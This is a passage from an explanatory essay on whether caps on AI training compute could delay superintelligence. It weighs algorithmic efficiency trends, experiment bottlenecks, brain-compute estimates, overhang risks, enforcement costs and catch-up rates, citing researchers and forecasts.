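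Forethought is also unsure what past scale-dependence implies about the future. Each level of compute may make a new set of methods useful. A cap would then keep methods that need more compute out of reach, while researchers gradually used up the rest. But past progress would also be a poor guide to how many methods remain at any given level. An invention that gives a threefold gain today might also give a hundredfold gain in a much larger run. If governments lifted a cap, developers might therefore get several years of postponed gains at once.

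### Experiments as a bottleneck

The other way a cap could slow progress is by making it harder to find new methods. A researcher who thinks of a better optimizer has to train models with it, compare them with models trained the old way, and repeat the comparison at larger sizes. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A small test can also make an important method look ordinary. The transformer's advantage was only about 6× at 10^15 FLOP but is extrapolated to be more than 100× at 10^23.

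Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure an AI system's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

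The model starts from two equations. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C).

Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on E, the compute spent on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The constant λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate for long enough, algorithms settle into growing in proportion to it:

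growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that companies divide their research compute between experiments and training runs in constant proportions. The two equations combine into

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute,

where γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from one per cent more training compute with the algorithms unchanged. Since time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of capability.

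Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same methods but differ in training compute. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation in time horizon, and 95 per cent after a correction for how efficiently each developer divided compute between data and model size. The slope flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families.

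Their forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows after about 2028. On the old trend, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that point in 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the slowdown delays the milestone by seven years. The delays would be longer if each extra FLOP helps less as models grow, and the flattening slope is weak evidence that it does.

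A halt is a more extreme case than a slowdown, but the equation for A covers it too. If experiment compute stops growing altogether and algorithms start out improving at a rate g, the solution is

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β).

Algorithms still improve, but more and more slowly. If efficiency starts out growing threefold a year (g ≈ 1.1) and, for illustration, β = 1, algorithms would be about 12 times as efficient after ten years, compared with 59,000 times if the threefold rate had continued. With β = 0.5, the gain would be about 42 times. Nobody has measured β well enough to choose between such values, but both gains are far below 59,000 times. If the assumptions are right, a freeze on experiment compute would achieve most of what MIRI wants from a research ban.

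The most important assumption is that compute, not the number or ability of researchers, limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues tried adding researchers to the model, using an estimate that gives researchers two-thirds of the weight in producing new algorithms. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But this calculation assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing by 1.6× a year, so it doesn't cover a sudden increase in research labour, such as AI systems might provide.

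### How much compute discoveries have needed

A cap limits the size of each run but not the total compute that researchers use for experiments. The difference matters a great deal if past discoveries needed only small runs.

The experiments above suggest that small runs are often enough to recognise a better method. Gundlach and colleagues could tell from runs of 10^18 FLOP or less that the transformer was better than the LSTM and that its lead was growing. An H100 chip could do a run of that size in under twenty minutes. The data experiment's main comparison trained 49 combinations of model design and training data with about 3×10^18 FLOP each, or 1.6×10^20 FLOP in total. One H100 at full speed could do that in less than two days, though the researchers needed further runs to find good settings. All of these runs would fall far below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft begins to require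 approval.

Finding a result takes more compute than confirming it, because most ideas fail. Whitfill and colleagues, drawing on earlier figures, estimate that training accounts for about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. But a company can spread its research compute over thousands of small runs, which a cap on each run wouldn't stop.

Some discoveries probably needed large models. Epoch AI suggests that training models to reason at length would have been a waste of time at the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and became important only at about the scale of GPT-4. Training the original GPT-4 took perhaps twenty times as much compute as MIRI's limit. A cap could keep researchers from noticing the next important method if it works only in models much larger than today's, but they could find it legally if it shows even a modest advantage in small runs, as the transformer did.

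MIRI's draft also lets existing AI systems keep running, which leaves a lot of computing power in use. A data centre with 100,000 H100s at full speed performs about 3×10^27 FLOP a year, enough for around 3,000 training runs at the 10^24 limit. The draft's research ban and the inspectors' list of approved methods would stop a company from using those chips to look for better algorithms. Without the research ban, any spare capacity could go to experiments.

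The experiment bottleneck is therefore an argument for limiting research compute, which a cap on training runs does only indirectly. A government could use the bottleneck without banning research by rationing compute for experiments. Inspectors already in the data centres might find this easier than judging which ideas were dangerous, although they would still have to tell experiments apart from ordinary use. Rationing would also miss runs small enough to fit on a few privately owned chips.

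### Data and post-training

Gundlach and colleagues studied training up to 2023 and ran no experiments on data or post-training. They cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute for the main training run. Their evidence may therefore not cover most of the recent gains.

Forethought thinks post-training is probably scale-dependent as well. Developers now train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. A model that almost never succeeds gives them little to reinforce, and small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought calls the evidence suggestive and says that no study has measured how the gain changes with FLOP.

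Comparisons of actual models fit the scale-dependence view less well. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, released five years earlier. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer model does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies an efficiency gain of two to five times a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* reports that, counting post-training, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell much faster from 2023 to 2025. If the gains had come only from the transformer's benefits growing with scale, smaller models would not have caught up with larger ones so quickly.

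Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may be part of the explanation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Distillation looks like a huge efficiency gain because the usual FLOP counts leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Developers could still distil large models during a halt if those models were trained beforehand. But distillation mainly helps a small model approach its teacher, and a cap would prevent anyone from training a better teacher. Distillation could therefore greatly reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities without bringing superintelligence much closer.

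A cap might slow progress in training data less than progress in model design. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment, data improvements from 2019 to 2025 cut the compute needed at 10^19 FLOP by a factor of 12, while improvements in model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Researchers can filter text without any large training run. Filtering may also help less as models grow, since a large model can learn from mediocre text and strict filtering leaves it too little to train on. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped small runs and hurt large ones. A cap would keep runs at the sizes where filtering helps more.

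It would have limits, though. Most of the datasets in the experiment came from the same public archive of web pages, and researchers can filter a fixed archive only so well. The experiment didn't cover synthetic data, which models generate and which might extend the supply.

### AI systems as researchers

AI systems already do some of the work of AI research. If they came to do most of it, a company could do the work of thousands more researchers by running more copies of a model, and the supply of human researchers would stop limiting progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume this will not happen, and their forecasts hold only if compute remains the bottleneck.

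Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software behind AI and so get better at improving it. It finds that this loop could accelerate progress even with a fixed amount of computing power. The two main obstacles it identifies are that fixed compute limits how many experiments can run at once and that each new generation of AI may take months to train. Forethought expects workarounds, partly because better algorithms also mean that experiments and training runs need less compute.

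Economists summarise the loop with a number called the returns to software research, which is 1 if doubling all the research effort ever spent also doubles efficiency. If the returns are above 1, each round of improvement leads to a bigger one and progress accelerates, while below 1 the loop dies out. A writer for Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. He thinks many of them assume too slow a rate of past progress, which would make the true number higher, but also count gains from growing training runs as the result of research, which would make it lower. He leans towards expecting compute to prevent an explosion, but gives a chance of about 15 per cent to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year.

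*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is firmer, treating the evidence that past algorithms favoured large scales as conclusive. It argues that a leap in algorithms from automated research could not bring arbitrarily large advances until developers had gathered the training compute to use them, which a cap would prevent. Small experiments can't support quite that much confidence. The argument is also weakest for improvements in data, which automated research may be best at finding. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's article, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt observes that many past improvements in data came from trying different datasets and seeing which worked, which automated researchers could easily do.

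MIRI's draft would leave today's models in use during the halt, so they could do efficiency research as well as their developers do now. If chips left for permitted uses ran both these models and their experiments, labour and compute would both be less scarce than the case for a cap without a research ban assumes. That case is much stronger if the halt begins before AI systems can run research projects on their own, which is when MIRI wants it to begin.

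### AI 2040 and the opposite policy

In July 2026, by contrast, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In their announcement, the researchers call it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they believe people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready.

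The plan Forethought describes would let training runs grow from about 10^26 FLOP in 2026 to 10^32 in 2035. That is roughly 4.6× a year, close to the pace at which frontier runs have been growing. Meanwhile, an international consortium would try to make most improvement come from additional compute instead of better algorithms. Officials would have some reason to prefer this, because they can count chips, and progress that depends on chips is easier to foresee.

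Forethought expects the plan to have trouble slowing algorithmic progress. It imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. At current scales, even a badly built transformer would then beat an LSTM perhaps a hundredfold, and a good one would beat it a thousandfold, so researchers would need little skill or luck to notice. As runs grew towards 10^32 FLOP, other scale-dependent methods would become obvious in the same way, and methods that are useless today would start to work.

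The AI Futures Project might answer that it wants to slow algorithmic progress, and that even a partial slowdown could gain ten years. But if most future improvements depend on scale, its research controls would have to get stricter every year as training runs grew, because each increase in compute would make the forbidden methods easier to find and more valuable.

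## The view that efficiency gains would defeat any cap

Even if a cap slowed efficiency gains to about 1.6× a year, the fixed limit in the earlier illustration would last only about fifteen years. Some researchers think every limit would eventually fail this way, and that lowering the limit only postpones the problem, because the computation that intelligence requires could fall below what inspectors can monitor. Some also think a cap would make matters worse, because better chips and algorithms would accumulate while it held, available to whoever broke it first, and governments would need increasingly harsh methods to enforce it.

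### How much computation a brain uses

The human brain can learn almost any skill, and researchers can estimate how much computing it does. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate. One is to count the signals that pass between neurons and work out how many operations a computer would need to reproduce their effect, which gives between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of one H100 chip, is enough to match what the brain can do.

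A cap limits the total, so the speed has to be multiplied by the time a person spends learning. Twenty years is about 6.3×10^8 seconds, which gives

10^15 × (6.3×10^8) ≈ 6×10^23 FLOP.

That is a little under the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft agreement bans training. If somebody knew how to reproduce a brain's learning on chips, the cap would permit it from the day it took effect.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives a lower estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). There he defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He counts about 10^14 connections between neurons, each carrying a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second, and allows one operation per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second.

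Byrnes would then divide by roughly 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's method could write it directly for a chip instead of imitating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but would need far more to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes acknowledges that he does not justify the figure of 100, and he treats 10^14 operations a second as a cautious upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card already on sale when he wrote, performs about 8×10^13. He put the chance that a PC with this card could run a human-level AGI at human speed at 75 per cent, provided that people had first spent about three years improving the algorithm.

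| Estimate | FLOP per second | FLOP in twenty years | Time for 16 H100s to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, top of range | 10^17 | 6×10^25 | 125 years |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 6×10^23 | 15 months |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10^14 | 6×10^22 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Carlsmith, bottom of range | 10^13 | 6×10^21 | 5 days |
| Byrnes, after dividing by 100 | 10^11 to 10^12 | 6×10^19 to 6×10^20 | 1 to 11 hours |

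Under MIRI's draft, monitoring starts for clusters of sixteen H100s. In the last two rows, a person's whole education would take less than 10^22 FLOP, and the draft requires no approval for training runs below that threshold.

The rows differ by a factor of up to a million, so a government can't use the comparison to decide where to set a limit. Byrnes's numbers may also be too low. Jacob Cannell, who criticised a draft of Byrnes's post, argues that training an AGI would take about 1,000 chips because of the memory it needs. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers, whereas few of the brain's connections are active at any moment.

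Byrnes also raised his estimate of how much an adult brain stores, from at most 10 gigabytes to at most 100, after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, a man who had reportedly memorised thousands of books. The new figure is more than the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for the card, but he kept his 75 per cent estimate. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median of 3×10^17 FLOP per second for an AI on a par with humans, about 3,000 times his upper bound for computing speed.

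A more basic objection is that evolution shaped a baby's brain over millions of lifetimes, and programmers might have to repeat some of that work. Byrnes accepts that the brain's wiring contains some fine-tuned detail, but thinks a small team could get it right by trial and error.

Byrnes's estimate is for running an AGI, and training one takes more computing. A human brain does about twenty times as much computing while growing from a newborn into a competent engineer of twenty as it does in one year of engineering work. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, extrapolated from language models and estimated that training an AGI would take several hundred million times as much computing as using it for a year. If the brain's ratio is the right guide, people could train an AGI from scratch on ordinary computers as well as run one. Byrnes doubts that it matters much which ratio is right, because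 he expects somebody to leak a trained model eventually, and others could then modify it with little computing.

### How little data a child needs

The brain also learns from much less text. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* puts a child's first two years of language learning at about 10 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion, about 1.5 million times as many. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on the child's tokens once would take only about 2×10^18 FLOP, which an H100 could do in under forty minutes. A method that got as much out of each word as a child does could therefore remove most of the reason for large training runs.

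There are small signs that this is possible. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* reports that the best language models come close to human grammar when they train on about as many words as children hear. But grammar is only a small part of what a dangerous system would need. Even in grammar, entrants to BabyLM, a contest for models trained on child-sized amounts of text, had not learned to produce and understand simple questions, which children can do by the age of two. The contest also let developers train a model on the same text as many times as they liked.

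Counting words also overstates the gap between children and language models. As critics cited in *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* point out, children learn by interacting with people and objects, get immediate feedback and have innate biases that help them learn. A language model gets only a fixed set of text. So nobody knows how much of the child's efficiency comes from a better algorithm that engineers could copy.

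### A different kind of AI

Developers might approach the brain's efficiency gradually, through many improvements like Muon, but Byrnes expects a jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent and that somebody will eventually find a different approach that does. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He thinks of it as a single learning algorithm that starts almost blank and learns to handle vision, language and long-term plans. The instructions for building it fit into the human genome, so the algorithm can't be very complicated, though nobody has yet worked it out.

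If the approach to AI changes, the relationship between compute and ability changes too, as it did in the move from LSTMs to transformers. Byrnes guesses that people could train AI built on a new approach with about one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of the original GPT-4's training compute would be about 2×10^22 FLOP.

A cap would be a poor defence against brain-like AI, even if officials could lower it quickly. Byrnes thinks that once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. He also thinks that getting from the first clearly relevant results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research and about two calendar years. In July 2026 he added that the steady efficiency gains of language models, so far as they are real, come from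 features such as their dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like AI wouldn't share.

He thinks banning the research would be no easier. The people who might find the new method test small models and publish what they learn, and he thinks regulating that is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He also worries that campaigns against language models help these researchers, who can say they dislike language models too. MIRI's third reason for restricting research, that someone may find another way to build AI, is a milder version of the same fear.

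### Why the brain gives no date

The cortex is good evidence that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but not that anyone is about to find it. Byrnes himself describes dozens of theories of how the cortex works, which contradict one another and have produced only toy simulations after decades of work. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better approach within five or ten years if language models stall. Another replied that training runs using about as much computation as a brain have only recently become cheap, so earlier failures are weaker evidence.

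Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have invented them years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, and compares the algorithm to an unproved theorem that may turn out to have a short proof. He guesses that AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years. On that estimate, it would probably arrive after a halt of a few years had ended but during a halt of several decades.

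Yudkowsky believes that the computing power needed for a human-level mind can fall almost without limit, but he still supports a treaty because he thinks the fall would be slow if people restricted the research. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably fit such a mind onto a 286, a computer chip from 1982. He also thought that humans might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995, but that getting close could take them a hundred or a thousand years.

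The argument also assumes that language models are a dead end. Byrnes states this belief without arguing for it in the post, and he expects the question to be settled fairly soon. If he is wrong, the most dangerous systems will come from the large training runs that a cap forbids. If he is right, a cap would do little good, and little harm unless it pushed talented people towards alternatives to language models.

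### What builds up while a cap holds

A cap could do harm through overhang. *Cruxes for overhang*, from the AI research group AI Impacts, defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if the rules allowed it, especially by using more training compute.

Scott Alexander found this worry common among people who were already afraid of AI. His *Pause For Thought*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes a 2023 debate about whether to pause AI development. Thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest training runs, but no one in the debate was willing to argue for exactly that, partly because of concern about overhang. Alexander explains that a short pause would slow work on algorithms only slightly, by leaving researchers with fewer large models to test ideas on, and would not slow the improvement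 of chips at all. When the pause ended, the missed progress would arrive in one jump, and developers would lose the chance to find faults in weaker systems first.

The jump after a longer halt could be much bigger. The researcher Matthew Barnett wrote that the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, the same budget would buy 10 to 32 times as many FLOP after ten years. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled every year, the budget would buy at least half a million times as much effective compute.

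A cap would also leave computing capacity idle. On the day a 10^24 FLOP cap ended, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could begin a training run a thousand times the old limit and finish it in about four months.

Most of that half-million comes from algorithms, so the size of the overhang depends on whether research continues during the halt. Even if officials managed to stop all efficiency gains, a developer would have cheaper chips and the chips left idle under the cap. The jump would still be large, because a research ban doesn't remove that unused capacity.

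The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same distinction in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper asks when launching a superintelligence would be best for people alive today, and leaves aside how to protect humanity's whole future. Bostrom writes that a pause could backfire if chips and algorithms keep improving until somebody lifts it, and explosive progress follows. In an extreme version, the pause lasts until dangerous models fit on consumer hardware, where nobody can govern them.

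One supporter of a pause answered that Bostrom was describing a failed pause, since a successful one would also stop work on algorithms. That may be true, but a pause that must also stop this work is much harder to achieve. The 2023 open letter asked only for a halt to large training runs.

### Whether the jump would happen

AI Impacts argues that the overhang from a cap leads to faster progress later only if the rules end suddenly or someone evades them, and only if developers can then catch up to where they would have been without the cap.

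AI Impacts describes two simple possibilities for how developers might catch up after a cap ends. They might return at once to the path they would have followed without it, or they might carry on from where they stopped at the old speed, so that a five-year halt would put them five years behind. AI Impacts expects something in between but doesn't know where. It suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, money and chips are not enough, and people need time to learn what to do with them.

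The recovery would probably be only partial, because developers would miss out during a halt on experience and resources that help them build the next model. A developer learns how to manage a 10^28 FLOP run partly by completing one of 10^27. New models also bring in revenue, investors, skilled staff and user data.

AI Impacts also rejects the idea that a cap would speed up work on algorithms by moving people from large training runs to research. It asks why companies weren't already making faster progress on algorithms if they easily could have. This argument suggests that a cap wouldn't speed up the threefold yearly gain, but it gives no reason to think that the gain would stop.

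A cap might end suddenly because it expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival country's breakthrough. AI Impacts recommends deciding in advance what comes next, for example raising the ceiling gradually. This would help if the cap ended in an orderly way, but not if a country defected. A country that trained a large model in secret would have all the published algorithms and cheaper chips, while countries that obeyed the cap could not train larger models. This version of the overhang argument should worry supporters of a cap most, and its strength depends on whether inspectors can find secret projects.

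### Barnett's argument from ever harsher enforcement

Barnett had a different worry, that a halt might never end. He put the chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions, at 10 to 50 per cent. Temporary bans often last longer than planned. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant. Barnett doubted that anybody could prove a new AI system safe, and he thought governments that foresaw a sudden jump from overhang would be afraid to lift the ban, which would prolong the halt at least for a while.

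Breaking the ban would also get cheaper. Barnett estimated in 2023 that 10^24 FLOP, roughly what a brain might use in thirty years, cost about $1 million. At that price, a superintelligence that took 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1 billion. The table shows how quickly that cost would fall if the price of computation halved every two and a half years, under three rates of algorithmic improvement: threefold a year, the 1.57× a year that researchers measured in small training runs, and none.

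| Years into the halt | Efficiency 3× a year | Efficiency 1.57× a year | No efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 5 | $1 million | $26 million | $250 million |
| 10 | $1,100 | $690,000 | $63 million |

In the first column, a project that only a rich company could afford becomes affordable for a small firm in five years and for a teenager in ten. Making chips scarce wouldn't help for long. Barnett calculated that if a ban raised the price of hardware tenfold, about a decade of ordinary hardware progress would cancel the increase.

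To stop efficiency gains instead, governments would have to act against small experiments and online papers. Barnett thought this would take worldwide monitoring and police who suppressed what people normally regard as free speech. He compared AI to tax havens, which survive because any country that refuses to cooperate with the others profits from doing so, and he expected the profits from AI to be much larger. He concluded that a halt lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he called this uncertain.

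Alexander agrees that a total stop is hard to imagine for more than a few years. Once people can train an advanced AI on a laptop, he writes, governments must ban computers, restrict them more and more severely, or accept that AI will happen. But he thinks the fear of a world dictatorship is silly. He argues that many voters dislike AI enough to support a ban, but not one that covers their laptops and gaming machines, and that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or don't comply. So he thinks people would abandon a cap before enforcing it became tyrannical.

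David Manheim replied to this kind of pessimism with examples of international agreements that worked, including the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He argued that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, and that none has led to global tyranny. Alexander adds a domestic example. He suggests that people a century ago would have said only a hypercompetent police state could stop Californians from building houses, yet California has more or less done so with planning rules.

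These examples ease the worry about tyranny more than the worry that a cap wouldn't last. Nobody has found a way to make the banned chemicals a thousand times cheaper every five years, but the first column of the table shows roughly that rate for AI.

That column can't continue indefinitely, though. After twenty years, the 10^27 FLOP requirement would have fallen to about 3×10^17, which on Carlsmith's central estimate is five minutes of one brain's computing. A superintelligence might learn more efficiently than a person, but Byrnes, who expects extremely low requirements, thinks that dropping functions such as smell would save only a factor of about two over the brain's own method. Rewriting that method for chips might save more. If he is roughly right, the fall would slow down or stop somewhere in the lower half of the brain table, which could well be too low for inspectors to do anything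 about.

Barnett's case also depends on a judgement about how great the danger is. He wrote that a police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but that the arguments had not yet shown that it was. Someone who shares MIRI's fears could accept everything he says about enforcement and still want a halt for as long as governments could maintain it.

### Planning around what governments can enforce

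The reader who told MIRI that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence concluded that a plan should start from what governments can enforce, not that a cap was pointless. This is sensible whatever the true requirement is. If superintelligence takes 10^26 FLOP, a ban above 10^24 leaves some margin, and a ban above 10^20 would add years to it but place an enormous burden on everyone else who uses computers. If 10^20 is enough, an RTX 4090 could do the computation in two weeks. Lowering the legal limit to that level would make gamers criminals without giving inspectors any way to catch them. So the possibility of very low requirements is a poor reason either to set a very low cap or to reject a higher one that might work.

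A government that followed this advice would pick the lowest limit it could enforce and prepare in other ways for the chance that it isn't low enough. Byrnes thinks the preparation matters more. He wants AGI to arrive later, but he expects controls on data centres to help only slightly. He also wants researchers to work out how to make brain-like systems safe while they still look unimportant. If the new method appeared, he thinks only secrecy could slow things down. A group far ahead of everyone else would have to keep its algorithms to itself and use its lead for testing, which he expects would gain months at best.

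Even the lowest enforceable limit may not stay low enough. A cap that eventually fails may still be worth having, depending on what happens while it lasts and how abruptly it ends. AI Impacts thinks that time is most valuable just before AI becomes very dangerous, when researchers have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of the threat. A cap that gained ten years early on and then collapsed could cause the world to rush through that period.

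## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that efficiency improves threefold a year, but published estimates range from under 2× to about 60×. After one year, a 10^24 FLOP cap would allow capabilities that previously required 2×10^24 FLOP if efficiency improved 2×, or 6×10^25 FLOP if it improved 60×. Part of the spread is noise, but researchers have also measured different things and called them all algorithmic progress.

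### Catching up and moving ahead

The catch-up rate is the factor by which the minimum compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls each year. It determines how quickly a compute cap becomes less effective.

Progress at the frontier means gaining abilities that no model has yet. Researchers want to know how much the best models would improve each year if methods got better but compute stayed constant. Measuring this directly would require training an enormous model with outdated methods solely as a test, so they train small models with those methods and extrapolate.

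Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft agreement, distinguishes followers' progress from progress at the frontier in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (December 2025). Followers have some advantages because they know the goal is reachable, may have learned how the leader got there, and can train a small model on the leader's output. But if extra compute helps less and less at the frontier, better methods could matter more there than for followers.

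A compute cap has to withstand both kinds of progress. Catching up lets developers legally train models as strong as the best from before the halt. To build stronger models, they would also need progress at the frontier.

### Image recognition and text prediction

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gave an early estimate of how much less compute newer programs needed to classify images as accurately as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Pilz and colleagues report that the requirement fell by 97.7 per cent between 2012 and 2019, which is 43-fold, or about 1.7× a year.

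The measured rate depends on the accuracy level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated it at several levels. The compute needed halved every 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy, every 5.4 months at 84 per cent, and every 20 days at 88 per cent, which was close to the best models of the time. The last rate would amount to a fall of about 250,000× over a year and should not be taken for a real trend. Few models reach the top levels, and they were released close together, so a line fitted through them can have almost any slope.

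The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted two standard collections of text, and used a statistical model to separate the benefit of more compute from the benefit of later methods. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95 per cent interval 5 to 14 months), or fell about 2.8× a year (1.8× to 5.3×). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2× to 6×, from a 2024 study.

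One of the paper's authors has since described its weaknesses in an article for Epoch AI. The statistical model assumes that every company has equally good methods at any given date, which he calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the forecast of AI time horizons, argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. After the data were updated, the interval widened to between 1.5× and 64×. The estimate also covers only the main training run, not post-training.

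### Many benchmarks on one scale

Text prediction is an indirect measure of what people worry about. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are closer, but most last only a year or two before the best models score near the maximum. To get a longer record, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks together using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assume that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

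score = S(α × (C − D)).

S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores together. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 a year.

A second equation relates capability to F, the FLOP used in training:

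C = k × log F + b.

Here k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. To estimate k, Ho, Denain and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by

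exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6× a year.

Small errors in k have large effects because k is in an exponent. The Llama 2 models alone imply about 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 models about 20×. The range across all three generations is 1× to 50×. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

Estimating k instead from every model with a known compute figure gave 2.7×. This is probably too low, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the calculation attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20×. The 6× figure is therefore a middle value among plausible choices, and the next estimate could easily be well above or below it.

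### The price of running a model

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year. To estimate how much of this came from better methods, they looked only at open models, which removes some effects of competition, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about 3× a year. For one set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 3.2×, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5× to 6.8×.

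That matches the threefold rate for training but doesn't necessarily confirm it, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run without reducing the FLOP needed to train it, which is what a cap limits. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post about large language models (LLMs), Byrnes argues that the two figures agree by accident. He attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distillation. As large models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which then exceed scores that used to require a large one.

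Scher also applied his own method, described below, to the price of each token and found that it fell by an average of about 82× a year. Newer models use many more tokens to answer the same question, so the price of a finished answer fell far more slowly. He took the price evidence as a small reason to expect slower catch-up in training too.

### Scher's fitted lines

Scher wanted to keep the statistics behind his estimate for recent models as simple as possible. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, keeping only those marked confident or likely. He measured capability with the company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmark scores. This gave him about 80 models from March 2023 to September 2025.

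He then chose capability levels from 5 to 65 points, in steps of five. For each level, he went through the models that reached it in order of release and kept a model only if it had used less compute than every earlier one. The models he kept show how the smallest amount of compute known to reach that level fell over time. He plotted their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the catch-up rate for that level.

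| Index level | Models that reached it | Models on the fitted line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210× |
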